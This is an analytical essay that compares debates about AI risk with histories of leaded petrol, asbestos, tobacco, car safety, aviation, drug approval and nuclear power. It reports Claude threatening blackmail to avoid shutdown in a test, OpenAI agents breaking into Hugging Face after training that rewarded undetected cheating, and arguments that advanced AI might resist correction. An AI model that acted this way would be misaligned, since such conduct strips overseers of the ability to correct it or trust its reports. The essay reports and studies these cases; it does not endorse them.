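The last column depends on debatable choices. If tobacco's count starts in 1950, when the evidence was much stronger, the delay shrinks to 15 years. A warning label is a far weaker measure than a ban, and shops still sell cigarettes. The manufacturers also didn't cause all the delay. Asbestos diseases can take 40 years or more to appear, so even honest manufacturers would have seen few of the eventual deaths in the early decades.

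### Leaded petrol: the warning or the injury?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) describes their examples as running from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. According to a summary on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, the book's explanations include that people who stand to gain money or glory are reluctant to see a danger, and that scientists in a young field tend to be too optimistic. Money mattered in the case of lead. Midgley calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

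Changing Lanes' newsletter essay *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) compares leaded petrol to AI products whose makers were careless, such as Amazon's software for screening job applicants. The software learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked women down. The essay compares AI that might kill everyone to mustard gas instead, because the danger of mustard gas was obvious from the start. Governments outlawed chemical weapons in 1925, only eight years after the gas appeared on the Western Front.

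Leaded petrol can support both uses because the evidence changed between 1922 and 1924. In 1922 no motorist had bought the fuel, so the scientists' warnings were predictions. If the main mistake was ignoring them, the case supports acting on credible warnings before a product exists, as Yudkowsky and Soares want to do. By the end of 1924 workers had died, the manufacturers were known, and chemists knew of alternatives. Someone who thinks the main mistake came then will want lawmakers to act on injuries they can already see, as Hanna and Bender ask when they list wrongful arrests and stolen wages.

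The deaths at the refinery did not settle whether the fuel would harm the public. The New York Times argued in November 1924 that the deaths were not a good enough reason to give up the fuel, because its proper use carried "no measurable risk to the public". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the 1925 conference that conditions would worsen gradually as lead poisoning developed, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. He was right, and a policy of waiting for measured injuries among the public kept the fuel on sale for half a century. On this point, the history supports acting on early warnings.

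The warning about leaded petrol had an unusually strong basis. Physicians had seen lead poisoning in workers for centuries, and David Edsall of Harvard said at the time that the existence of a hazard was not in question. The uncertainty was about how much lead people would absorb from exhaust. By contrast, nobody has observed a superintelligent system harming anyone, and experts dispute whether one would. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore cite leaded petrol to show that companies and officials ignore good warnings, but they need other arguments to show that their own warning is good. Shariatmadari similarly objects that many predictions of catastrophe have failed.

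Experiments on current AI models are the nearest equivalent to the data Midgley lacked. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a test in which Anthropic gave its model, Claude, control of a fictional company's email account. Claude found messages saying that it was about to be shut down and that the employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few options, much as a toxicologist might give an animal a very large dose. Such a result can show that a hazard exists, but not how often the behaviour would occur in normal use. Anthropic says that after it made changes, Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested.

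### Asbestos: harm that is hard to remove

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, said in 2019 that he thought of machine learning "kind of as asbestos", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the research centre he directs. He meant that machine learning turns up everywhere although nobody explicitly chose to install it, and that its hidden faults may appear only once it is too hard to remove. Berkman Klein Center (2020) repeats the comparison in connection with health care. It also gives his example of how easily image software can fail, in which MIT students changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat and Google's software identified it with complete certainty as guacamole.

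Asbestos illustrates Zittrain's point because it stays in walls and roofs after sales end, and people who have already breathed it in may fall ill decades later. *History of Asbestos Ban in Hong Kong* reports that new cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, rose in the city from under 0.5 per million people in 1976–1990 to 2.5 per million in 2006. Leaded petrol would not illustrate the point, because people's exposure fell quickly once the lead was gone from the fuel.

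AI resembles asbestos more in settings where it is hard to remove. A software supplier can replace a faulty model with an update, perhaps overnight, which is much easier than taking asbestos out of a ceiling. Removal is harder if a hospital depends on the software and no longer employs the people who used to do the work. It may be impossible if the developer has let anyone download the model, since copies will survive on other people's computers. Owners of old buildings often have to search for asbestos that nobody recorded, which is a reason to record where AI is in use before anything goes wrong.

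Zittrain worries about products already in use, but the injury he fears has mostly not happened yet. In that respect, his concern resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, although his subject was medicine and hers was the collapse of civilization.

### Tobacco: who controls the evidence?

In "The Grey Hoodie Project", Abdalla and Abdalla compare tobacco companies' research funding with the money that technology companies give to universities. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, which included a covert search by Philip Morris for European scientists without tobacco connections who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. The two researchers examined the CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a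 large technology company. When they also counted past jobs and funding during graduate study, the figure rose to 32 of 33.

The larger figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single internship years earlier is enough to include someone and the funding of another 16 professors was unknown. Their data show that 48 of 83 AI researchers with known funding, again 58%, had received company money directly. If the companies had set out to buy off their critics, one might expect them to have funded ethics researchers at a higher rate than other AI researchers, but they had not.

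Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to have proved such a plan. They argue that funding influences research even when nobody intends it to, because academics who need grants tend to choose questions that funders like. That is plausible, and the four universities are influential, but the survey counted financial ties and did not measure whether they changed anyone's conclusions. Better evidence of direct interference comes from internal documents, leaked to journalists, in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that technology companies have done more good than tobacco companies, and that it is much harder to link an algorithm to damage to democracy than to link smoking to a death.

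*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses tobacco to warn against waiting for proof. It quotes three calls for caution with the topic removed and invites readers to guess the source of each. One was made to Congress by a cancer doctor in 1965 during the debate over tobacco, one comes from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one comes from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. The three are hard to tell apart, but honest and manufactured doubt can use the same words, so the members of Congress could be right about AI even though the doctor was wrong about cigarettes.

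Casper and colleagues accept that people who call for evidence-based AI policy are a varied group. They object more strongly to undisclosed interests. A 2024 article calling for such a policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers would judge an argument for caution differently if they knew its author might lose money from regulation.

This use of the tobacco analogy applies to sceptics of both present harms and future risks. The members of Congress wanted scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, said there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Casper and colleagues recommend treating limits on what developers may do with AI differently from rules about how developers work, such as duties to register large systems and report accidents. They think a lack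 of evidence can justify delaying the limits but is a reason to adopt the reporting rules sooner, because those would produce the evidence. Leaded petrol supports their argument, since a duty to publish safety data would have revealed in 1922 that General Motors had none.

### Do AI companies use fear as tobacco companies used doubt?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives who say AI might kill everyone have the same purpose as the cigarette makers who played down their product's dangers. The cigarette makers asked for more research when governments threatened regulation, while AI executives responded to government discussions of discrimination and deepfakes by talking about future catastrophes, which made the existing problems look small and suggested that only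 the companies could control their creations. Kayser-Bril adds that technology companies still use the cigarette makers' method elsewhere, as Meta and YouTube did when they called the evidence weak in a 2026 lawsuit over addictive design. Hall et al. (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, likewise argue that such alarm strengthens industry insiders and hides conflicts over electricity, water and labour.

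Kayser-Bril calls the AI companies' strategy "radically new" and notes that even the nuclear industry always minimized its risks. But if no earlier industry tried this strategy, the history of tobacco cannot show that it works, or that people who talk this way are insincere. His main evidence is the timing, and that the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept building. The release of ChatGPT explains the timing at least as well as his account does. For the moratorium, the Future of Life Institute had asked all laboratories to stop together, and a company that stopped alone would have helped its rivals. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret agreement. He thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story was powerful and used it, which they could have done while believing it.

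The tobacco companies' use of voluntary agreements is a closer parallel. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company, which showed that the industry knew its voluntary codes on labelling and marketing did not work. The companies promoted them anyway to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Tobacco companies had also professed great concern for health in the Frank Statement. So a company can sound responsible to avoid regulation, and an AI company might do this by warning about extinction while offering to regulate itself.

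If the companies supported binding rules that would hurt their business, that would count against this suspicion. In November 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the decisions about AI, and that he had always argued for regulation (Fortune, 2025). This is only modest evidence, because a company gives up little by favouring regulation in general. Support for a specific law that would delay Anthropic's own products would be more convincing. Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help his business. He told CBS that some of the company's claims can be checked now and that the rest will depend on the future.

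Anthropic has also published unflattering facts about its product. Besides the blackmail test, it disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. The cigarette makers of the 1950s kept what they knew to themselves, but disclosure would have cost them far more in sales. A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer has a reason to stop buying them, while a business that hears AI may become dangerously powerful may decide to start using it. CBS News reports that Anthropic's warnings have not stopped it from gaining customers, and that about 300,000 businesses use Claude.

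AI companies have acted most like tobacco companies on matters that have little to do with extinction. Examples include Google's instruction to its scientists and Microsoft's failure to publish a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users, which Casper and colleagues say dismayed many AI researchers. If the whistleblowers' allegations about OpenAI's staff agreements are true, that company also tried to keep safety problems from regulators. These cases support the critics' distrust of the companies, but they are not evidence that the loud warnings are a trick, because they involve silence about danger.

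To show that, critics would need a document like the 1989 plan, such as a message in which an executive privately dismissed the risk of extinction or proposed talking about it to keep a law on current products off the agenda. Kayser-Bril cites no such document. The absence of one from the public record is only weak evidence that none exists, because researchers published the first study of the tobacco companies' internal documents in 1995, more than forty years after the meeting at the Plaza Hotel.

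## What are cars, aircraft and medicines cited to show?

Travelling by car or airliner is far safer than it was a century ago, and drug companies must now show that a medicine works before selling it. People on both sides of the AI dispute credit regulation with these improvements and want similar regulation for AI. Cars are the easiest case to check because American road death figures go back to 1900.

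### Nader's case against the carmakers

For decades, American road-safety policy focused on building better roads, enforcing traffic laws and teaching people to drive. In the mid-1950s, doctors who treated crash victims began to talk about a "second collision", in which the people inside a car hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen. Drivers might cause a crash, but manufacturers designed the interiors that people were thrown against. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’* describes how Ralph Nader, then a law student, learned of the idea and saw it as a reason for the federal government to regulate car design.

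Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that manufacturers could have prevented many deaths but preferred to blame drivers (O'Shea, 2020, *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*). Nader calculated that the industry spent 23 cents per car on safety research and $700 per car on the annual model change, which was mostly styling. John Gordon, the president of General Motors, had told a safety conference in 1961 that concentrating on the car instead of the driver was a mixture of "defeatism and wishful thinking".

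Senate hearings in 1965 embarrassed General Motors. Under questioning from Robert Kennedy, its executives said the company had spent about $1.25 million on outside safety research in a year when it made a profit of $1.7 billion. General Motors later put its total annual spending on safety at $193 million, but the comparison had already hurt its reputation. The company also hired private detectives to find information that would discredit Nader, and had to apologize when this came out. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966.

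The agency that enforces the act, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets safety standards for new cars and can force recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the agency does not approve each model before sale.

O'Shea thinks technology companies have treated users much as carmakers treated drivers, blaming them for giving away their privacy or falling for political extremism when the product's design was partly at fault. The Third Bit blog post *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* adds that competition won't fix a danger that buyers can't see. Car buyers can compare prices and styling but can't work out how likely a car's suspension is to make it roll over. Job applicants can't judge the risk from an employer's screening software either, and they didn't choose the software.

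### How much did regulation achieve?

The long-run death rates are from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The 2025 figure is a projection from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

| Year | US road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
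| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1975 | 45,500 | 3.43 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 36,640 (estimate) | 1.10 |

The death rate in 2025 was 80% lower than in 1966, but it had already fallen by 77% between 1921 and 1966, before the act could have had any effect. Quillette claims that there was more progress in the half-century before the act than in the half-century after it, but the proportional difference is small. The rate fell by 82% from 1916 to 1966 and by 78% from 1966 to 2016. It had also risen by 12% between 1961 and 1966, and after the act it fell every year for a decade.

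Safer new cars take years to replace old ones, so that timing can make the act look more effective than it was. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane, a retired NHTSA analyst, separates the causes better. Kahane used studies of how much each piece of equipment reduces the risk of death to estimate how many more people would have died without it. For example, if 1,000 unbelted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars built to 1960 standards, steering columns that absorb energy would have cut the deaths to 879. Adding seat belts would have cut them to 510, and adding airbags to 381.

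Applying this method to the crash records, Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 3,058 lives in 1975 and 27,621 in 2012. If those people had died, the 1975 death rate would have been about 3.66 instead of 3.43, so safer cars explain only about a tenth of the fall since 1966. Kahane suggests that the energy crisis and the ageing of the baby boomers, who were leaving their most dangerous driving years, also reduced deaths in the 1970s. Vehicle technology mattered much more by 2012, when the rate was 1.14 and would have been about 2.1 without it. That is still far below the 1966 rate of 5.50, so much of the fall had other causes, such as better roads, medical care and action against drunk driving.

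Other estimates are much larger. Nader wrote in Common Dreams (2021) that more than four million lives had been saved since Congress created the agency, and O'Shea cites a safety group's figure of 3.5 million. The 3.5 million figure is roughly what results from assuming that the death rate would have stayed at its 1966 level until 2014. That assumption attributes everything that made driving safer to regulation, including changes that were under way long before. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a figure of 860,000 lives saved between 1968 and 2019.

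Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, attribute about 63% of the benefits of vehicle safety equipment to federal requirements and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. The two are hard to separate, because a company may fit something early when it expects a rule. They estimate that the equipment cost about $1 trillion over 52 years and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion. Most of the benefit is the value they place on avoiding early death and lost quality of life, but the savings in medical bills, lost work and other economic costs alone came to $3.7 trillion. NHTSA published this assessment of its own rules, so some caution is reasonable, but the estimates would have to be far off for the costs to exceed the benefits.

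Seat belts account for more than half of the 613,501 lives that Kahane estimates vehicle technology saved from 1960 to 2012. According to ABC 17 News, the federal government required belts in cars by 1968, but no state made people wear them until New York did in 1984. The number of lives saved each year by all vehicle technology then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to over 11,000 in 1988. Kahane attributes the increase mainly to the state laws. Most cars had had belts for years, but many people were not wearing them.

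### The sceptical account of Nader

Quillette uses this history to argue that Nader may have harmed road safety. By blaming manufacturers, he and his allies in Congress "gave drivers a free pass". Nader opposed compulsory seat belt use, telling a government hearing in 1983 that Prohibition had shown such laws were futile. Countries that acted faster on seat belts and drunk driving overtook the United States on road safety. Between 1972 and 2011, road deaths fell by about 41% in the United States and by 81% in the Netherlands.

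The comparison is less damning than it looks, because Americans drove more than twice as many miles in 2011 as in 1972, and deaths per mile fell by 75%. But Nader was wrong about belt laws, as the figures from the 1980s show. He was also at least partly wrong about the Chevrolet Corvair, the rear-engined car he opened his book with. NHTSA later tested it and found it no more likely to go out of control or roll over than some other cars of its time. The lawsuits over the Corvair were lost, withdrawn or settled for small sums, but its sales had collapsed by then.

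The sceptics are also right that safer design began before Nader's campaign. Before the 1966 act, the General Services Administration, which buys vehicles for the federal government, had begun to insist on padded dashboards and stronger windscreens. Manufacturers then adopted most of the changes for all their cars. Quillette prefers this approach to the act and traces several of the most effective improvements to it, including the energy-absorbing steering column. That is an argument for a different kind of government pressure, since the manufacturers were responding to the state as a very large customer. Governments also buy a great deal of software and could use the same method on AI companies without a new law.

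Quillette warns technology companies that politicians prefer attacking an unpopular business to regulating voters. It argues that companies, governments and users share the blame for what has happened on the internet. This is partly fair, but the history of seat belts suggests that rules for manufacturers and rules for users work best together, since a law on wearing belts would have achieved nothing in cars without them.

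### Aviation and the investigation of accidents

In their *Atlantic* article *Robots Are Already Killing People*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) ask why anyone should worry about a theoretical superintelligence when machines are already causing deaths. They begin with Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant. In 1979 he climbed into a storage rack because a robot was working too slowly, and the one-ton machine hit him in the head and killed him. Workplace robots caused 41 recorded deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017.

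Schneier and Ottenheimer say aviation may be the best model for preventing such deaths. Congress began to regulate flying in 1926, after many fatal accidents, and experts now examine every airline crash closely so that manufacturers and airlines can change their designs and procedures. Price based his rough upper limit for AI risk on the very low accident rate of modern airliners, whereas Schneier and Ottenheimer are more interested in how the industry achieved that rate. It did so partly by spending more on safety. O'Shea reports that in the 1960s spending on aviation safety work was $53,000 per death, compared with $166 of research per road death.

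An investigation of a crash can reveal facts that a criminal case leaves out. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Millar and Heppner (2023) report in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* that the software detected her but did not recognize her as a pedestrian, and that the distracted safety driver did not brake in time. Investigators discovered that Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system so that it would not interfere with the experimental software. Prosecutors charged the driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber. Someone who followed only the criminal case would not have learned of Uber's decision, which might have led to Herzberg's death.

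### Medicines and proof before sale

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was reviewing an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors elsewhere were giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. It was already on sale in 46 countries, according to Third Bit. The drug affected the nerves of some adults, and Kelsey wanted to know more about how it crossed the placenta. The manufacturer repeatedly pressed her to approve it, and each time she asked for more data. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed at least 10,000 children, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs, but very few were in the United States.

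Congress reacted in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to show that a drug worked and to obtain informed consent from the people they tested it on. They also stopped drugs from going on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object in time. Americans had escaped thalidomide before these changes because Kelsey relied on a 1938 law that already required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe.

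Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market without knowing that it caused birth defects. She did so because the company had not answered her questions, and the law put the burden of proof on the company. No such law covered leaded petrol when scientists questioned it in 1922, so General Motors could start selling the fuel without answering their questions.

### Both sides ask for the same institutions

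Several proposals from people concerned with present harms borrow from these industries. In "Datasheets for Datasets" (2018), Timnit Gebru and six colleagues suggested that anyone who releases data for training AI should publish a document like the datasheet that lists an electronic component's characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It would explain how the dataset's creators collected it, whom it represents and what it is unsuitable for. Gebru and her colleagues also pointed to cars and clinical trials, where tests designed around men had left women less well protected. Software tested mostly on one group of people can fail others in the same way.

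In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by how dangerous and how hard to understand they were, set standards for them, and require approval before sale for the riskiest. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, studied the FDA as a model in 2024. It valued the approval requirement for making companies produce information about their products that they might otherwise never collect, but it did not recommend copying the agency wholesale.

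Millar and Heppner take something narrower from medicine. They do not ask for clinical trials of AI before release, but they object that companies test risky systems on members of the public who don't know they are taking part. They cite Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company has labelled a "beta", or unfinished, version for years, and an experiment in which Facebook altered the emotional content that 689,003 users saw. They want three protections that patients in medical trials already have:

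- *Informed consent*: people should know that they are part of a test and what it might do to them.
- *Standard of care*: a test should not remove protection that people would otherwise have, as Uber's did when it disabled Volvo's brakes.
- *Adverse event reporting*: companies should disclose injuries so that others can judge whether a test should stop.

People who fear a catastrophe ask for much the same. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, often compares AI to medicines. A drug company has to persuade independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its risks, and he wants the same requirement for developers of the most powerful AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, said in a 2025 TED talk that a sandwich has more regulation than AI. Tegmark has made a similar comparison with restaurants.

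The sandwich remark is an exaggeration, because laws against fraud and discrimination also apply to AI, and people can sue over injuries from chatbots. It is more accurate about inspection, since a health inspector can close a kitchen before anyone gets sick, while most AI products reach the public without any official examining them. But inspectors know what makes a sandwich dangerous, whereas nobody has a comparable list of what to look for in a system more capable than people.

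### Driverless cars and the cost of delay

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* that a demand for proof can also kill people if it delays a product that is safer than the one it would replace. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created national rules for driverless cars and overridden some state laws. Unions, trial lawyers, insurers and safety campaigners opposed them, and some warned that the public would become "crash test dummies". Both bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer believe that introducing driverless cars earlier would have saved many of them. They fear that the more than 1,500 AI proposals now pending across the country will cause similar delays.

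Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but they don't estimate how many they would have prevented. If driverless cars had done 1% of American driving in those seven years, at half the death rate of human drivers, they would have saved about 1,400 lives. If they had been twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would have caused about 2,800 more deaths. The result depends on how safe the cars were at the time, and Herzberg's death in 2018 shows that at least one company's software was not ready. Frazier and Thierer say that driverless cars are now far safer than people, but their essay gives no crash rates to support this, and the claim would not establish how the cars of 2017 compared.

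The argument is sound in principle, because delaying a useful technology can also harm people. It is strongest for AI that would take over a dangerous task, such as driving or diagnosing disease. It is much weaker for a tool that clones voices, because delaying it leaves few people worse off. Frazier and Thierer want "real-world results, not speculative fears" to guide policy, but companies need a way to get those results without exposing everyone at once. Drug companies give a new medicine to small groups before larger ones, and driverless cars have spread city by city.

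### What would an AI company have to test?

Tutt and Tegmark worry about different dangers, but both would make companies supply evidence of safety, at least for the riskiest systems. Deciding what that evidence should cover is harder, especially for a system with many uses. NHTSA can specify how a car must perform in a crash, and a drug trial tests a particular dose for a particular illness. A company could similarly check whether its software for screening job applicants rejects equally qualified men and women at different rates. But a general-purpose chatbot might write a poem, give medical advice or help a criminal, and its developer cannot test every use.

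Companies have an incentive to have their products judged only by their intended use. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite a TIME report that OpenAI lobbied European officials not to classify models like ChatGPT as high-risk, supposedly because it did not intend them for high-risk uses. They compare this to the owners of the *Titanic* claiming that nobody need inspect the lifeboats because the ship could also sail in warm water. Their complaint is about products on sale, but people who fear extinction have even more reason to make it. Those people want systems tested for what they can do, such as help to design a pathogen or resist being shut down, regardless of their intended use.

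Approval before sale may also come too late for such systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. Drug regulation partly addresses this problem, because an American company generally needs the FDA's permission before it tests an unapproved drug on people. An AI regulator that followed this model closely would have to oversee dangerous experiments inside the laboratory as well as finished products.

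## How far do past product failures tell us about AI?

An argument from analogy concludes that things alike in some known respects are probably alike in another. It is strong when the shared features caused the outcome in the older case and no difference would stop them from causing it again. General Motors, for example, controlled the safety tests of leaded petrol and stood to earn a fortune from the fuel, which helps to explain why the results were so reassuring. An AI company that tests its own products has a similar incentive, so the comparison supports outside testing. It provides no evidence about how dangerous the AI is, because lead was poisonous regardless of who controlled the tests.

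### Five features to compare

| Feature | Tobacco, leaded petrol and asbestos | Car and air crashes | AI harms in use | Feared AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available at the time of the decision | Medical findings, which makers disputed or hid | Crash records | Documented cases, but often no reliable count | Theory, laboratory tests and conflicting forecasts |
| Delay before harm | Years or decades | None | Usually short, longer for social effects | Unknown |
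| Reversibility | Exposure can end, but disease is often permanent | Makers can fix the design, but deaths are permanent | Companies can usually change the software, and money can repair some losses | None for extinction |
| Chance to learn from accidents | Poor, because illness appears late | Very good | Good where someone investigates | Good after limited failures, none after one that people cannot stop |
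| One responsible maker | Often hard to identify | Usually identifiable | Clear for a faulty hiring tool, unclear for a flood of false information | Perhaps identifiable, but no court could act after extinction |

Many harms from AI already in use closely resemble older product failures. When a hiring tool rejects qualified women, investigators can find the fault and the maker can correct it, much as carmakers replaced rigid steering columns. Slower social harms, such as a loss of trust in the news, are more like leaded petrol, because no single accident reveals them and many companies contribute. The catastrophes people fear from AI don't fit either group of past hazards well. The evidence for them is weaker than the medical evidence against lead was in 1922, and extinction would be harder to reverse than anything else in the table.

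Delay and responsibility mostly affect which remedies will work. The chance to learn from accidents matters more because it determines whether trial and error can make AI safe. The evidence available at the time also matters more, because people have to decide whether to believe a warning before they know the outcome.

### Can AI become safe by failing first?

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that AI safety should be the newest branch of a much older discipline. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity each have their own safety science, but engineers in all four build in backups, watch for problems while they can still correct them, and revise the rules as evidence accumulates. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed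 or tested a practical fix. The sample probably understates interest in extinction, since many people who worry about it publish online without peer review.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that fixes for present systems won't scale up to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures, and standards for AI could develop the same way. She also wants AI developers to have an equivalent of aviation's confidential database of near misses. She accepts that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges", but doesn't discuss whether any of them might prevent safety standards from developing gradually.

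Yudkowsky and Soares believe that one of them would. Their argument has four steps:

1. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and changing the design.
2. This works only if people survive each failure and can still change the design.
3. A system able to overpower people could stop them from switching it off or correcting it.
4. The first such system therefore has to be safe before anyone has seen how one behaves.

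Tests on weaker AI systems may be poor evidence about stronger ones, because a system that would certainly lose a conflict with people might behave well for that reason alone. India's World's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the situation as an experiment with no undo button. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares want people to treat superintelligence as a sensible nuclear engineer would treat a reactor behaving strangely, by shutting it down immediately.

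Chernobyl, one of their examples of an ignored risk, shows how little time people may have to react. On 26 April 1986, operators running a safety test on the plant's fourth reactor had disabled several protective systems and brought the reactor into an unstable state at low power. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite sections at the ends of the control rods at first sped up the reaction in part of the core. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor. Soviet engineers had seen the same effect at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it.

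The accident also supports Kasirzadeh, because the nuclear industry got a second attempt even though the operators did not. Engineers modified the other reactors of the same design, and one at Chernobyl itself kept running until 2000. Chernobyl is good evidence that an accident can develop faster than the people in charge can respond, and that organizations ignore known faults. But it cannot show that an AI accident would leave nobody to learn from it, the claim that separates Yudkowsky and Soares from most safety engineers. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of their book, Collier complains more generally that many of its examples don't quite make sense.

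Even if there were only one attempt, it could succeed. The first crewed Moon landing did, after earlier missions had rehearsed almost every stage of the flight. But the engineers understood the physics well, whereas AI developers can't yet explain much of what their systems do. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is therefore strongest if developers' understanding stays poor while capabilities rise quickly. It is weaker if capabilities rise gradually, because the first system to resist correction might be only slightly stronger than one people had already studied, and might fail in a way they could contain.

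The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure that people survived and could study. Melanie Mitchell blamed weak security, and Breakthrough Journal also points to impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power, and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. Engineers can work on all of these, as accident investigators would expect. But the rewards for undetected cheating should worry both sides, because a stronger system trained the same way might hide its failures so well that engineers would learn nothing from them.

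*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test that bears on this disagreement. Ordinary governance is working if audits, deliberate attempts to break systems, and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and it is not working if harm grows faster than oversight. The test is useful for fraud, discrimination and cyberattacks, which happen often enough to measure. It would not detect a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, so years of falling accident rates would reassure Kasirzadeh more than they would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares.

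### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

Academic comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are mostly about weapons and treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. She found that researchers use the analogy in three main ways:

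- *To supply concepts.* Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, countries refrain from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage the attempt.
- *To identify mistakes.* After the Second World War, the American Baruch Plan would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead might fail for the same reason.
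- *To make bold proposals respectable.* Officials once seriously discussed giving up a national monopoly on the atomic bomb, which makes it easier to propose international control of the chips used for AI.

Hatz argues that these uses don't require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar, and that differences can be instructive too. For example, inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, so some researchers have concluded that an AI treaty should control chips, which are physical objects. This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas. But someone who wants to show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons needs a much closer similarity, or separate evidence.

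Hatz's selection rules probably made the nuclear analogy look more useful than it is. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so short critiques that dismissed the comparison would usually not have qualified, though she does discuss them. She also reports a warning from some of the researchers she reviewed that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check how it would have gone under different policies.

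Proposals based on nuclear regulation require a closer resemblance between AI and nuclear power, because they copy existing rules. One would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a limit set in advance. Nuclear engineers found such risks hard to estimate. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite a 1975 American report that put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per year of a reactor's operation. The upper figure was a hundred times the lower one, and they say the estimate left out human error. AI developers would have even less evidence, since nobody has operated the systems that cause most concern.

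### The warnings that proved false

People who compile lists of ignored warnings usually start with a disaster and look back for someone who predicted it. They seldom look for equally confident warnings about disasters that never happened. This is a form of selection bias, where the choice of cases distorts the result. Readers can learn from such a list how people come to ignore a good warning, but not how often warnings turn out to be right.

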